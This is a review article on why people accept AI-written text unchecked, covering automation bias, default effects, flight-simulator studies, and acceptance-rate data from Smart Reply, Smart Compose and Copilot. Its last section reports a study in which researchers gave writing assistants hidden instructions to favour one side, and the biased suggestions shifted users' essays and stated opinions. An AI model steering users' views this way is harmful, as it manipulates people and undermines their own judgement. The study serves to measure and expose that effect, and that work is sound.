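# Why people accept AI-generated text without checking it: automation bias, default effects and the sense of control

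## The two explanations and how to test them

Programs that write text are now built into email clients, word processors, code editors and hospital record systems. Some respond to requests, as chatbots do, while others fill in a draft or offer inline suggestions, which appear at the cursor and can be accepted with one key. People often keep such text with little or no checking, and researchers usually explain this in one of two ways. Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants and neglecting contrary information. A default effect is the tendency to keep an option because it is already in place or because keeping it takes no action. Some researchers combine both explanations with perceived agency, the user's feeling of controlling the text and being free to change or reject what the machine offers. They claim that this feeling makes people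 more willing to accept the text.

Suppose an architect opens a client's email and finds that her mail program has already drafted a reply. It includes the sentence "We will send the revised plans on Friday, as agreed." The client's message, visible just below the draft, gives the agreed day as Wednesday. She reads the draft through once and sends it.

On the automation-bias account, she kept the sentence because she trusted a date supplied by a program. She either never compared it with the client's message or compared the two and went with the program. She would have looked more closely at the same sentence from a new human assistant. On the default account, the source hardly mattered. She kept the sentence because it was already in the reply and sending it took no extra step, while changing it meant stopping, deleting and typing. She would have kept a human assistant's sentence just as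 readily, and if the reply box had been empty, she would have written "Wednesday" herself.

Both explanations predict the same email unless something in the situation changes. If the cause is automation bias, the suggested remedy is to give people a better sense of the program's error rate, whereas for a default effect it is to start them with an empty reply box.

### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

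Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

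A commission error is acting on or keeping wrong output from an automated system, such as shutting down the wrong engine because the system recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The architect's "Friday" is a commission error. If the client had also asked what a staircase would cost, and the architect had not noticed that the draft left this out, that would be an omission error.

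*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Both the report and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which covers the 1999 article, describe 80 students split into two equal groups.

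Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone. The trials contained 100 such events. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

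Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The instruments, the events and the joystick task were the same for everyone, so the aid must account for the gap.

On average, the aided students also followed 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65% of the opportunities to make this error, and 23% of the students followed all six. The 65% has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no false directives to follow. It therefore measures how often the error happened, but not how much of it was due to the directives being automated. Research on text has the same problem, since nobody can keep a flawed machine-written sentence where no machine has written one. The closest thing to a control is to attribute the same sentence to a different author.

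Skitka reports that students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid helped on the 88 events that it handled properly (83.03 against 71.85). The abstract of the 1999 article states that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. An aid can cause new errors and still leave its users better off overall, so leaving a sentence unread isn't always a failure.

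On average, the students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy but still followed it into error. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its directives, while they put those figures at about 81% and 82%. Students' beliefs about the aid did correlate with their errors. Those who agreed that the aid had made them more accurate followed more false directives (a correlation of 0.59), and so did those who said it had let them off-load responsibility (0.66). Students who guessed that the aid gave more bad directives obeyed fewer of them (−0.44), although Skitka's closing summary states this last result backwards. With 39 students and a questionnaire given after the task, these correlations cannot show what caused what.

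In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention. They treated automation bias and complacency, the slackening of monitoring when a system seems to be working, as overlapping effects of the same cause. Jovchevski and colleagues quote their view that both are responses, conscious or not, to overtrust in the system. In outline, the explanation is that people with too much to watch closely neglect whatever the aid already covers, because that seems safest. While the aid is right, this does no harm, and each uneventful trial makes them a little less likely to check the next time. When the aid then fails, nobody is looking at the gauge that contradicts it, even though it is in plain view. Parasuraman and Manzey also held that the bias is stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. AI-generated text is closer to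 the first case, since a finished sentence is a very specific recommendation.

A lapse of attention can lead to a commission error in several ways. The person may skip the cross-check, do only part of it, or look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. The error can also happen without a lapse, when the person sees the conflict and follows the machine anyway. The architect's email would look the same in all of these cases.

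Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where users follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from strong automation bias, where they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with misplaced deference. Looking at the evidence without noticing what it shows fits neither category neatly. For them, an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. If no message or record had named the agreed day, sending "Friday" would have been a mistake but not automation bias. They also exclude cases where an unreasonable workload leaves the operator no chance to verify.

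Much of this theory grew out of settings where several tasks compete for attention, whereas revising an email is a single task. This difference may not matter much. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as when clinicians interpret heart tracings alongside a computer's reading.

Alberdi (2009) cautions that the word "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of why people err with computer support, and can lead organisations to adopt training or procedures that leave some of the causes in place. A second experiment in Skitka's report, in which 144 students flew the same simulation alone or in pairs, gives this concern some support. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on every directive or telling students that they must verify. Teaching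 students about omission and commission errors did help with false directives. They then followed an average of 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 after ordinary instructions. The teaching made no difference to omission errors, so people apparently learn to distrust a directive more easily than they learn to notice when the system has failed to give one.

### Default effects

Research on defaults developed through studies of insurance, pensions and organ donation, most of which did not involve machines. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* that teachers of the subject often begin with one figure, from Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 study of organ donation.

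Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some read that they had just moved to a state where people were donors only if they signed up. Others read that everyone there was a donor unless they opted out. Both groups could change the default with a mouse click. The rest had to choose with no default. The share who ended up as donors was 42% in the opt-in group, 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

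The figure for the opt-out group barely differed from the figure for the group without a default. Almost all of the gap between the two default groups therefore came from the opt-in condition, which kept the figure below what people would otherwise have chosen. Without the group that had no default, the experiment could not have shown this. Similarly, testing whether a ready-made draft pulls writers towards its content requires knowing what they write in an empty box.

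Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Where people had to sign up, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had agreed to donate. Where the law presumed consent, the share counted as consenting ranged from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 otherwise. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a follow-up field review, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health care that makes transplants possible. A default can thus change recorded choices a lot but outcomes only a little. Similarly, a suggestion can affect what a writer accepts at the cursor more than it affects the finished text.

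Johnson and Goldstein proposed three mechanisms that lead people to keep defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues call them ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it takes some. Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Endowment means that people compare other options with the default as if they already had it. Because losses weigh more with them than equal gains, giving it up feels worse than never having had it. The architect may have wanted to save herself some typing, taken the draft as advice, or felt that cutting a finished sentence meant losing something.

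The two main explanations overlap in the case of endorsement. If she kept "Friday" because she took the draft as the program's considered advice, she was both keeping a default and trusting a machine. Her behaviour would change if the text were not already in place, or if she believed something different about the program.

An inline suggestion is not strictly a default when it first appears, because the user must press a key to accept it and can reject it by continuing to type. It becomes a default only once it is in the text. Users may still accept a suggestion because pressing a key takes less effort than writing a sentence, but that is different from being reluctant to change text that is already there.

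Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opting in with opting out. The average default effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied far more than chance would produce, with an I² of 98%, meaning that sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Forty-six results were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices and smaller ones in environmental choices. Their effects were also larger when people could see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Ease was not among the factors linked to larger effects, which is a little surprising because people often attribute acceptance of machine-written text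 to laziness.

White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, points to the null and negative results in that pool and examines decision time as a possible limit on defaults. Across four experiments, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments, defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. If this carries over to writing, the default effect should be at the strong end of the range for a suggestion that someone accepts in half a second.

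Researchers also disagree about the average effect of nudges more broadly. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves the options open, and defaults are one kind. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, a meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so averages over published studies tend to be too high, and two groups of critics tried to correct for this. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several statistical models of the bias. Barnabás Szászi and colleagues used a single model, in which a study's chance of publication rises sharply at set levels of statistical significance. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), Maier's group got a corrected average of 0.04 and Szászi's group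 got −0.01.

Data Colada objected to the pooling itself, arguing that an average over such different interventions describes none of them. Maier's group agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the issue was important. Their letter, quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, had already allowed that some nudges might work even where the evidence is against an average effect. The debate continues. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, corrected for publication bias in research on behavioural measures without financial incentives and reached the conclusion in their title.

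The default effect may still be real, because an average near zero across many techniques could combine strong defaults with useless reminders. But the critics do give reason to treat the estimate of 0.68 as uncertain. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies with a method called trim-and-fill, which looks for gaps in a plot that should be symmetrical and fills them in. It added eight studies and raised the estimate to 0.80, which would imply that researchers had left their largest effects unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution, because a related test for asymmetry often gives false positives when studies vary this much. Defaults evidently have large effects in some settings and none in others, and 27 points is a poor forecast for something as different as a drafted email, where the user can keep half and rewrite the rest.

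### Explanations that need neither bias

The architect may have been satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The draft was polite and answered the client, so she stopped looking. If that is the explanation, she would have stopped just as early with a colleague's wording or her own, and she would have kept looking longer with a contract than with an email.

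Or she may have believed the sentence because it read well. People tend to judge a text to be better when it is easy to read, a quality called processing fluency. Language models write smoothly whether or not the facts are right, so their smoothness is a poor sign of accuracy. If this explanation is correct, she would have caught the same wrong date in a clumsy sentence, whoever had written it.

The last rival makes her behaviour sensible. Checking takes time, most sentences are fine, and many mistakes cost little. A reasonable economy of checking follows a simple rule, which is to check when

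p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the text contains a flaw, d the chance that checking finds it, L the loss if the flaw slips through, and c the cost of checking. (The d here has nothing to do with effect sizes, for which statisticians use the same letter.) The left side is the loss that a check can expect to prevent.

Suppose a draft has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would take an hour to fix (p = 0.05, L = 60 minutes), and the reader finds four in five such flaws (d = 0.8). Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so a five-minute check would waste time on average, even though it would sometimes catch a real mistake. If the flaw would take only ten minutes to fix, the limit drops to 24 seconds. If the flaw would still take an hour but the reader finds only three in ten (d = 0.3), the limit is 54 seconds. People who know they rarely spot errors in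 a certain kind of text therefore have a legitimate reason not to look for them.

The rule does not justify the architect's failure to check, though. The client's message was on the same screen, and comparing the dates would have taken perhaps five seconds. With an hour at stake and d at 0.8, a five-second check is worthwhile unless fewer than about one such sentence in 580 is wrong. The economy of checking explains most when checks are time-consuming. It does little to explain why people ignore evidence in plain view, which is what interests researchers on automation bias.

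The rule can also fail because the writer makes the effort of checking, c, while the loss from an error often falls on whoever receives the text. If the client has to rearrange a builder's week around the wrong day and the architect never hears about it, her decision not to check follows the rule only if she leaves out other people's losses.

Saving attention may explain some of the errors that students made in the flight simulator, but it does not fit the whole pattern well. Glancing at a gauge took their eyes off the joystick task, and with only course credit at stake, they had little to lose by missing an event. Yet on average they believed that the aid went wrong nearly one time in five, and the more often people expect an aid to go wrong, the more they ought to check it. If the students were saving attention for the joystick, their tracking should also have improved. Skitka found no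 significant difference in tracking, and students in the two groups reported the same effort.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The most common measure of how people treat machine-written text is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that the user accepts, whatever their quality. Software can log this rate without anyone judging the suggestions, but it is weak evidence of bias because it doesn't distinguish accepting good suggestions from accepting bad ones.

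If nine of ten suggestions are sound and one is flawed, a careful reader accepts the nine and rejects the other. An inattentive reader accepts nine in ten at random. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, so telling them apart requires two other measures. The flawed-acceptance rate is the share of wrong or unsuitable suggestions that the user accepts. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for sound suggestions minus the flawed-acceptance rate, in percentage points. The table adds a third reader, who does worse than random.

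| Reader | Acceptance rate | Rate for sound suggestions | Flawed-acceptance rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all the sound ones and refuses the flawed one | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Takes nine in ten at random (average) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Takes the flawed one and refuses one sound one | 90% | 89% | 100% | −11 points |

The overall acceptance rate is a weighted average. If S is the acceptance rate for sound suggestions and F is the rate for flawed ones, the overall rate in this example is 0.9 × S + 0.1 × F. Raising F from 0% to 100% therefore raises the overall rate by only ten percentage points. As the machine makes fewer mistakes, the overall rate reveals less about how often users accept them.

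A low acceptance rate doesn't show that someone is checking carefully either, since a person who accepts three suggestions in ten at random is no better at telling good ones from bad than a person who accepts nine in ten at random. In the flight simulator, the aided students responded correctly to 94% of the events where the aid was right and followed 65% of its false directives. The gap of about 29 points suggests that they caught some of the aid's errors, though they still followed most of its false directives. This is only a rough measure, because a student could reach the correct response from the gauges alone.

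To calculate any of this, experimenters need to know which suggestions are flawed, so they either plant flaws or have experts grade the text afterwards. Planting gives exact numbers, but the planted flaws may be unlike the mistakes real systems make, or more frequent than users would normally meet. According to the checking rule, people who meet more flaws should check more.

### Separating the explanations

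A high flawed-acceptance rate can have several causes. Readers may have trusted the machine, left the text as it was by default, liked the prose, or been unable to spot that kind of flaw in anyone's writing. An experimenter can separate these explanations by keeping the text the same and changing one thing about the situation. The table gives each explanation's rough prediction for the flawed-acceptance rate.

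| Explanation | Readers believe that a person wrote the text, not a machine | The text stands beside an empty box, not in it | Refusing the text takes more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Default effect | Little change, unless the default works as a recommendation | Falls | Rises |
| Satisficing | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Processing fluency | Little change | Little change | Little change |
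| Economy of checking | Changes only if readers expect a different number of flaws | Little change | Rises, because finding a flaw is worth less when fixing it costs more |

Changing the stated source is the most direct test for automation bias, and it provides the control group that the simulator experiment with false directives lacked. But people who learn that a machine wrote a text may change their estimate of p, and if the machine does make fewer mistakes than a person would, trusting it more is good judgement. To account for this, the experimenter can tell everyone the same error rate, or let them experience it over many trials, before comparing the labels. Any remaining difference between the labels is then automation bias.

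To test for a default effect, an experiment can show two groups the same AI-generated text for the same length of time, with the text already in the box for one group and the box left empty for the other. If the wording or viewing time differed, the group with the empty box might do better only because it had more time to think or never read the flawed sentence. Another group, which writes without seeing any AI-generated text, shows how often people make the mistake unaided and corresponds to Johnson and Goldstein's group without a default.

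Making AI-generated text harder to refuse tests whether people accept a default because refusing takes effort. If they do, requiring an extra keystroke or a reason for refusing should raise acceptance. It should do so for both sound and flawed text, however, so discrimination between them may hardly change. A study that recorded only total acceptance would show that people had become more compliant, but not whether they had become worse at telling good text from bad. Satisficing and the economy of checking predict the same rise, so this change cannot establish a default effect by itself.

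An experimenter learns most by combining these changes in one design, because their effects may depend on each other. For example, a draft in the reply box might persuade people only when they think a capable program put it there. Changing only the source or only the placement would then reveal part of the effect, but not that endorsement caused it.

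## Suggested email replies and code completions in daily use

Companies whose products suggest text record what users do with the suggestions. These logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, and users make those decisions while doing their own work. But companies can rarely tell from the logs whether a suggestion was sound, so they mostly publish acceptance rates. These range from 10% to nearly 50%, and much of the difference comes from what each company counts and how selectively its software offers suggestions.

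### Gmail's short replies and sentence completions

In 2016, Google's email app Inbox had a feature called Smart Reply. Under some incoming messages, it offered three short replies, such as "Sure, I'll be there," that the user could choose with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) explains that one model first estimated how likely the recipient was to answer from a phone. If the estimate passed a threshold, a second model picked replies from a fixed set of common sentences. The software then dropped any reply that meant the same as another. If the remaining choices included a yes but no refusal, it replaced the third choice with a refusal.

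About 11% of messages passed the threshold for Google's Smart Reply to offer suggestions, and people used it for 10% of the replies they sent from phones. The 10% is a share of replies sent, so it doesn't show how often people used a suggestion when they were offered one. The same figure is consistent with very different rates of use. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 110 of them come with suggestions. If people send 100 replies and use a suggestion for 10, they have used one on 9% of the messages that offered them. If they send 500 replies and use a suggestion for 50, that rises to 45%.

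Of the suggested replies that people used, 45% had been listed first, 35% second and 20% third, so people passed over the first suggestion more than half the time. But they could have chosen among the three without checking any of them against the message.

Smart Compose, which Chen, Lee and colleagues described in *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), made inline suggestions that continued the user's sentence. The model looked for continuations at almost every keystroke, but Gmail displayed only the best one, and only if its length-adjusted probability passed a threshold. Google set this threshold according to how often it wanted suggestions to appear.

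Chen and colleagues reported that Smart Compose saved users over a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so this averaged less than one character per user per week, although the feature did not work in every language. They also reported that adapting the model to each user's style raised the acceptance rate by about 6%, but they did not give the rate itself, so it could have risen from 20% to 21.2% or from 50% to 53%.

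They also tested how well candidate models predicted emails that people had already written. For one model, 67% of the phrases that passed the threshold matched the writer's next words exactly, including 85% of single words and 32% of five-word phrases. Many suggestions were thus what the writer was about to type anyway. Someone with a sentence already in mind needs only a glance to see whether the grey text matches it, but the architect who kept "Friday" had no such sentence in mind.

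### Copilot and later coding assistants

GitHub Copilot makes inline suggestions in a code editor, from the rest of a line to a whole function. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) analysed four weeks of use by 2,047 programmers. An "opportunity" was a moment when the software's rules indicated that a suggestion might be appropriate. The average programmer had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 382 of these were mostly unchanged and 241 were completely unchanged. The table shows the different percentages that can be calculated from these averages.

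| Counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | Opportunities | 14% |
| Suggestions accepted | Opportunities | 4% |
| Suggestions accepted | Suggestions shown | 27% |
| Suggestions accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | Suggestions shown | 13% |
| Suggestions accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | Suggestions accepted | 48% |
| Suggestions accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes | Suggestions accepted | 76% |

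Ziegler and colleagues contrast GitHub Copilot's usual acceptance rate of 27% with 10% for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier Microsoft tool. They suggest that the two tools differed in the kinds of completion they offered or in their interfaces.

Recent acceptance rates for similar tools are close to Copilot's. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the cloud-based completions they see in JetBrains editors. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites an acceptance rate of about one third for Copilot at ZoomInfo, a business-data company. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that Google's programmers accept 45% of suggestions from a more specialised tool, which adapts newly pasted code to fit the code around it. All these rates are for code, and companies have published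 much less about prose.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share was just over a quarter in late 2024. Like Smart Reply's 10%, this is a share of the finished output, so it leaves out everything the engineers turned down.

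The acceptance rate also depends on the threshold for displaying a suggestion. JetBrains displays only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. Programmers accept 30% of the displayed completions, which is about 10% of all those that fit. If a new filter removed 50 of every 100 displayed suggestions, all of them ones that programmers would have refused, the acceptance rate would double to 60% without anyone reading more or less carefully.

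Some companies also measure how much accepted text remains in place. At Google, 58% of the characters that the pasting tool adds are still there after 30 minutes, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), which covers a tool for writing IT automation scripts, calls the initial acceptance rate misleading because users can delete or heavily rewrite what they accept. Under a stricter definition of acceptance, users accepted 49.1% of the tool's suggestions.

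Other companies count acceptances per user. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GitHub replaced its separate completion model with a model built for edits. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22%, and the characters that users accepted and kept for 30 seconds fell by 19%. Programmers may have refused more of the new model's suggestions or may have seen fewer, and a count per user doesn't show which. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a trial in which a faster model raised accepted lines per user by 9.6%, although the acceptance rate stayed about the same.

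### Whether a refusal means that someone checked

These rates show that programmers don't accept whatever appears, since they refuse about seven suggestions in ten. But a refusal is evidence of checking only if the programmer read the suggestion, and Copilot also records a refusal when someone keeps typing something else.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied what programmers do while using Copilot. They gave 21 people at a large company coding tasks of about 20 minutes. Straight afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing between one recorded event and the next. They accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, with individual rates from 14% to 61%.

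The participants' acceptance rate depended heavily on what they were doing when a suggestion appeared. They accepted 7% of suggestions that arrived while they were writing new code, 11% while they were writing a prompt for Copilot and 12% while they were thinking about what to write next. When they were considering the suggestion itself, they accepted 80%, according to the study's table, although its text also gives 70%. The overall rate was therefore low largely because many suggestions came at a bad time. Programmers may also stop to consider only the suggestions that look promising, so the 80% does not mean that their standards were low.

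In 61 cases, participants said they had put off thinking about a suggestion, which meant accepting it without fully checking it and planning to check it later. They accepted 98% of these suggestions, and these made up roughly one in six of all their acceptances. Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons. The editor displays suggestions in plain grey and adds the colours that make code easier to read only after the programmer accepts it. Copilot also sometimes suggested code one line at a time, so a programmer could not judge the first line before seeing the next few. These suggestions were about as long as the ones participants checked first, so length didn't explain the behaviour.

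Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. In 53% of the cases where they put off checking, they did it immediately after accepting. Including this later work raised the average checking time for these suggestions from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds. A log that stops at acceptance would therefore understate how carefully these programmers checked suggestions.

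The other 47% of cases are harder to interpret, because the programmers may have checked the code a few minutes later or not at all, and nobody graded it for errors. Accepting first also makes the suggestion the default, so it stays in the code if the programmer forgets to come back to it.

Habit may matter as well. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers tended to accept suggestions more often when they or their projects had higher acceptance rates in the past. This could mean that some developers accept suggestions more readily, or that their work is easier to predict.

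*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) used an eye tracker to measure how closely programmers read code. Students worked on a Minesweeper game for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, they typed for ten minutes and watched the partner type for the other ten. The 15 students with usable eye-tracking data looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, 664 when the partner was typing and 696 when they were typing themselves. Five programmers who did not know where the code came from rated samples from the three conditions as about equally readable, so differences in readability probably don't explain why the students spent less time looking at the code with Copilot.

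Al Madi suggests that automation bias might explain why students looked at the code somewhat less when working with Copilot, and saw some accept suggestions with little or no inspection. But the averages cover whole sessions, including code that students typed themselves while Copilot was on. A partner who talks about the code may also draw attention to it. Students produced more code in the same time with Copilot (19 lines against 11 and 15), so they may have had less attention to give each line, although the difference in output did not reach Al Madi's threshold for significance. Al Madi did not test whether students missed errors because they looked less.

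### Suggested replies and loss of agency at work

*Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023) proposes a broader model of how suggested replies affect their users. It defines agency as the capacity to choose and to act on the choice, and argues that people who use AI can unintentionally transfer some of their agency to the machine. Wenker distinguishes this from perceived agency, because people can feel fully in control when they are not.

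In the model, users lose agency mainly through priming. A suggestion brings a certain kind of answer to mind, and the user's reply then resembles it. Automation bias, complacency (here, checking too little because attention is elsewhere) and situational pressures such as lack of time also affect how much agency the user loses.

Wenker's experiment tested only priming and time pressure. It took place at two German companies whose works councils, which represent employees, would not allow questions that might touch on personal work performance, so it could not test complacency or automation bias. Some participants made comments that fit complacency, such as "you don't have to read the emails quite so carefully", but these cannot show how common complacency was or whether it led to worse replies.

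The 346 participants answered twelve emails based on a sales manager's real correspondence. For each one, they could choose from three suggested replies or write their own. One group saw suggestions written by employees, another saw suggestions generated by AI, and a third saw the same AI suggestions but had only a few seconds to answer.

To test for priming, Wenker used software that scores text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The employees' suggestions averaged 0.36 and the AI-generated suggestions averaged 0.55. Participants' replies averaged 0.47 with the employees' suggestions, 0.58 with the AI's, and 0.64 with the AI's under time pressure. Wenker concluded that the suggestions primed people and reduced their agency.

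This inference is weak. Participants used a suggestion for nearly nine emails in ten, so their replies consisted largely of the suggestions. More positive options would produce more positive replies even if everyone had chosen deliberately. To find out whether the suggestions changed what people would have said, Wenker would have needed a group that saw none, an option he considered but rejected because that group would have had no suggestions to score.

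More surprisingly, participants used AI-generated suggestions less often when they had to hurry. They used one for 83.0% of emails under time pressure and 87.4% without it, compared with 92.1% for the employees' suggestions. Three emails account for most of the drop under time pressure. Use of a suggestion fell from 67% to 59% for an email that asked for an arrival time, from 91% to 73% for one with an indirect second question, and from 70% to 54% for one with two direct questions. For the other nine emails, the average drop was only about 1.3 percentage points. People in a hurry still took suggestions that fitted, but were quicker to abandon ones that didn't and type their own answer. This does not contradict White's finding that defaults are stronger when people decide quickly, because these suggestions were not already in the reply.

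Even so, more than half of the hurried participants used a short suggestion to answer the email that contained two direct questions. Wenker did not grade the replies, so it is unclear how many left a question unanswered.

Wenker's rates of 83% to 92% are not directly comparable with Copilot's 27%, because Wenker counted emails rather than suggestions. Each email came with three suggestions and participants could choose only one, so using a suggestion for 87.4% of emails means accepting about 29% of the suggestions shown. Wenker also excluded emails for which the AI generated no suggestions.

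### What an acceptance rate can rule out

Ziegler and colleagues consider the acceptance rate useful for comparing small changes to a model, but warn against relying on it alone. A company could cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other, which would probably turn one acceptance into two without helping the user. Their survey also suggests the rate partly reflects how people feel about a tool. Programmers with higher acceptance rates felt somewhat more productive (a correlation of 0.24), but the share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with feeling productive.

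The overall acceptance rate can only set an upper limit on the share of flawed suggestions that users accept. If users accept 30% of suggestions and 60% of all suggestions are flawed, they accept at most half of the flawed ones. But if only 20% are flawed, they could accept every flawed suggestion and still reject 70% of suggestions overall. A low acceptance rate is therefore reassuring only when the tool is often wrong.

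Survival rates have a similar weakness. A suggestion may remain after ten minutes because the user checked it and found it sound, or because nobody looked at it again. Colleagues may catch a mistake much later. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers using AI tools. Time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per submitted change had all grown several times faster than the developers' individual gains. These trends do not prove that unchecked suggestions caused the bugs, but they include checking and errors that a log of accepted suggestions would not record.

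## Opinion essays written with autocomplete

Acceptance logs record that someone pressed a key but not why, so for *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they wrote a short opinion essay with inline suggestions. They also reanalysed the logs of 1,291 essays from an earlier experiment. They argue that default effects, automation bias and the writer's sense of still being in control all make people more willing to accept AI-generated text.

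Writers can check a suggested sentence in an opinion essay only against their own opinion, so it can't be wrong in the way that "Friday" was wrong in the architect's email. It can still be unsuitable if the writer doesn't believe it or would have made a different point without it. Both research teams used an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, to make this influence easy to see.

### The 2023 experiment

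The logs came from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply, in at least five sentences, to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant whose suggestions favored the view that social media is good, and 491 to write with one whose suggestions favored the view that it is bad.

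The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the software sent the text to the model with a hidden instruction to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. It placed a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model's suggestions otherwise tended to match the writer's own opinion. About 1.5 seconds after the pause, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear in grey, letter by letter. Writers could press Tab to accept one word at a time, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

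A separate group of 500 people labelled the opinion in each sentence. Among people who wrote alone, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios, which would mean that the favourable assistant raised the 28% to about 44%, not 57%.

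The assistants also affected people's answers in a survey after the task. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by 0.19 standard deviations.

Participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the assistants must have caused these differences. But the experiment cannot show which feature of the assistants was responsible, because no group saw the same sentences in a side panel or believed that a person had written them. The assistants may simply have given people arguments they had not thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the essays favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence rather than moving towards it as people saw more arguments.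 This is weak evidence, since the assistant could suggest a good argument the first time the writer paused.

Writers composed 63% of their sentences without help, wrote 25% jointly with the assistant and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four writers accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the essay. They also considered whether people accepted suggestions to finish quickly. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good), the assistant shifted essays by 0.38 when people finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. White found a similar pattern with defaults. In the essay study, though, writers chose their own pace, and the slower ones may already have had firmer opinions.

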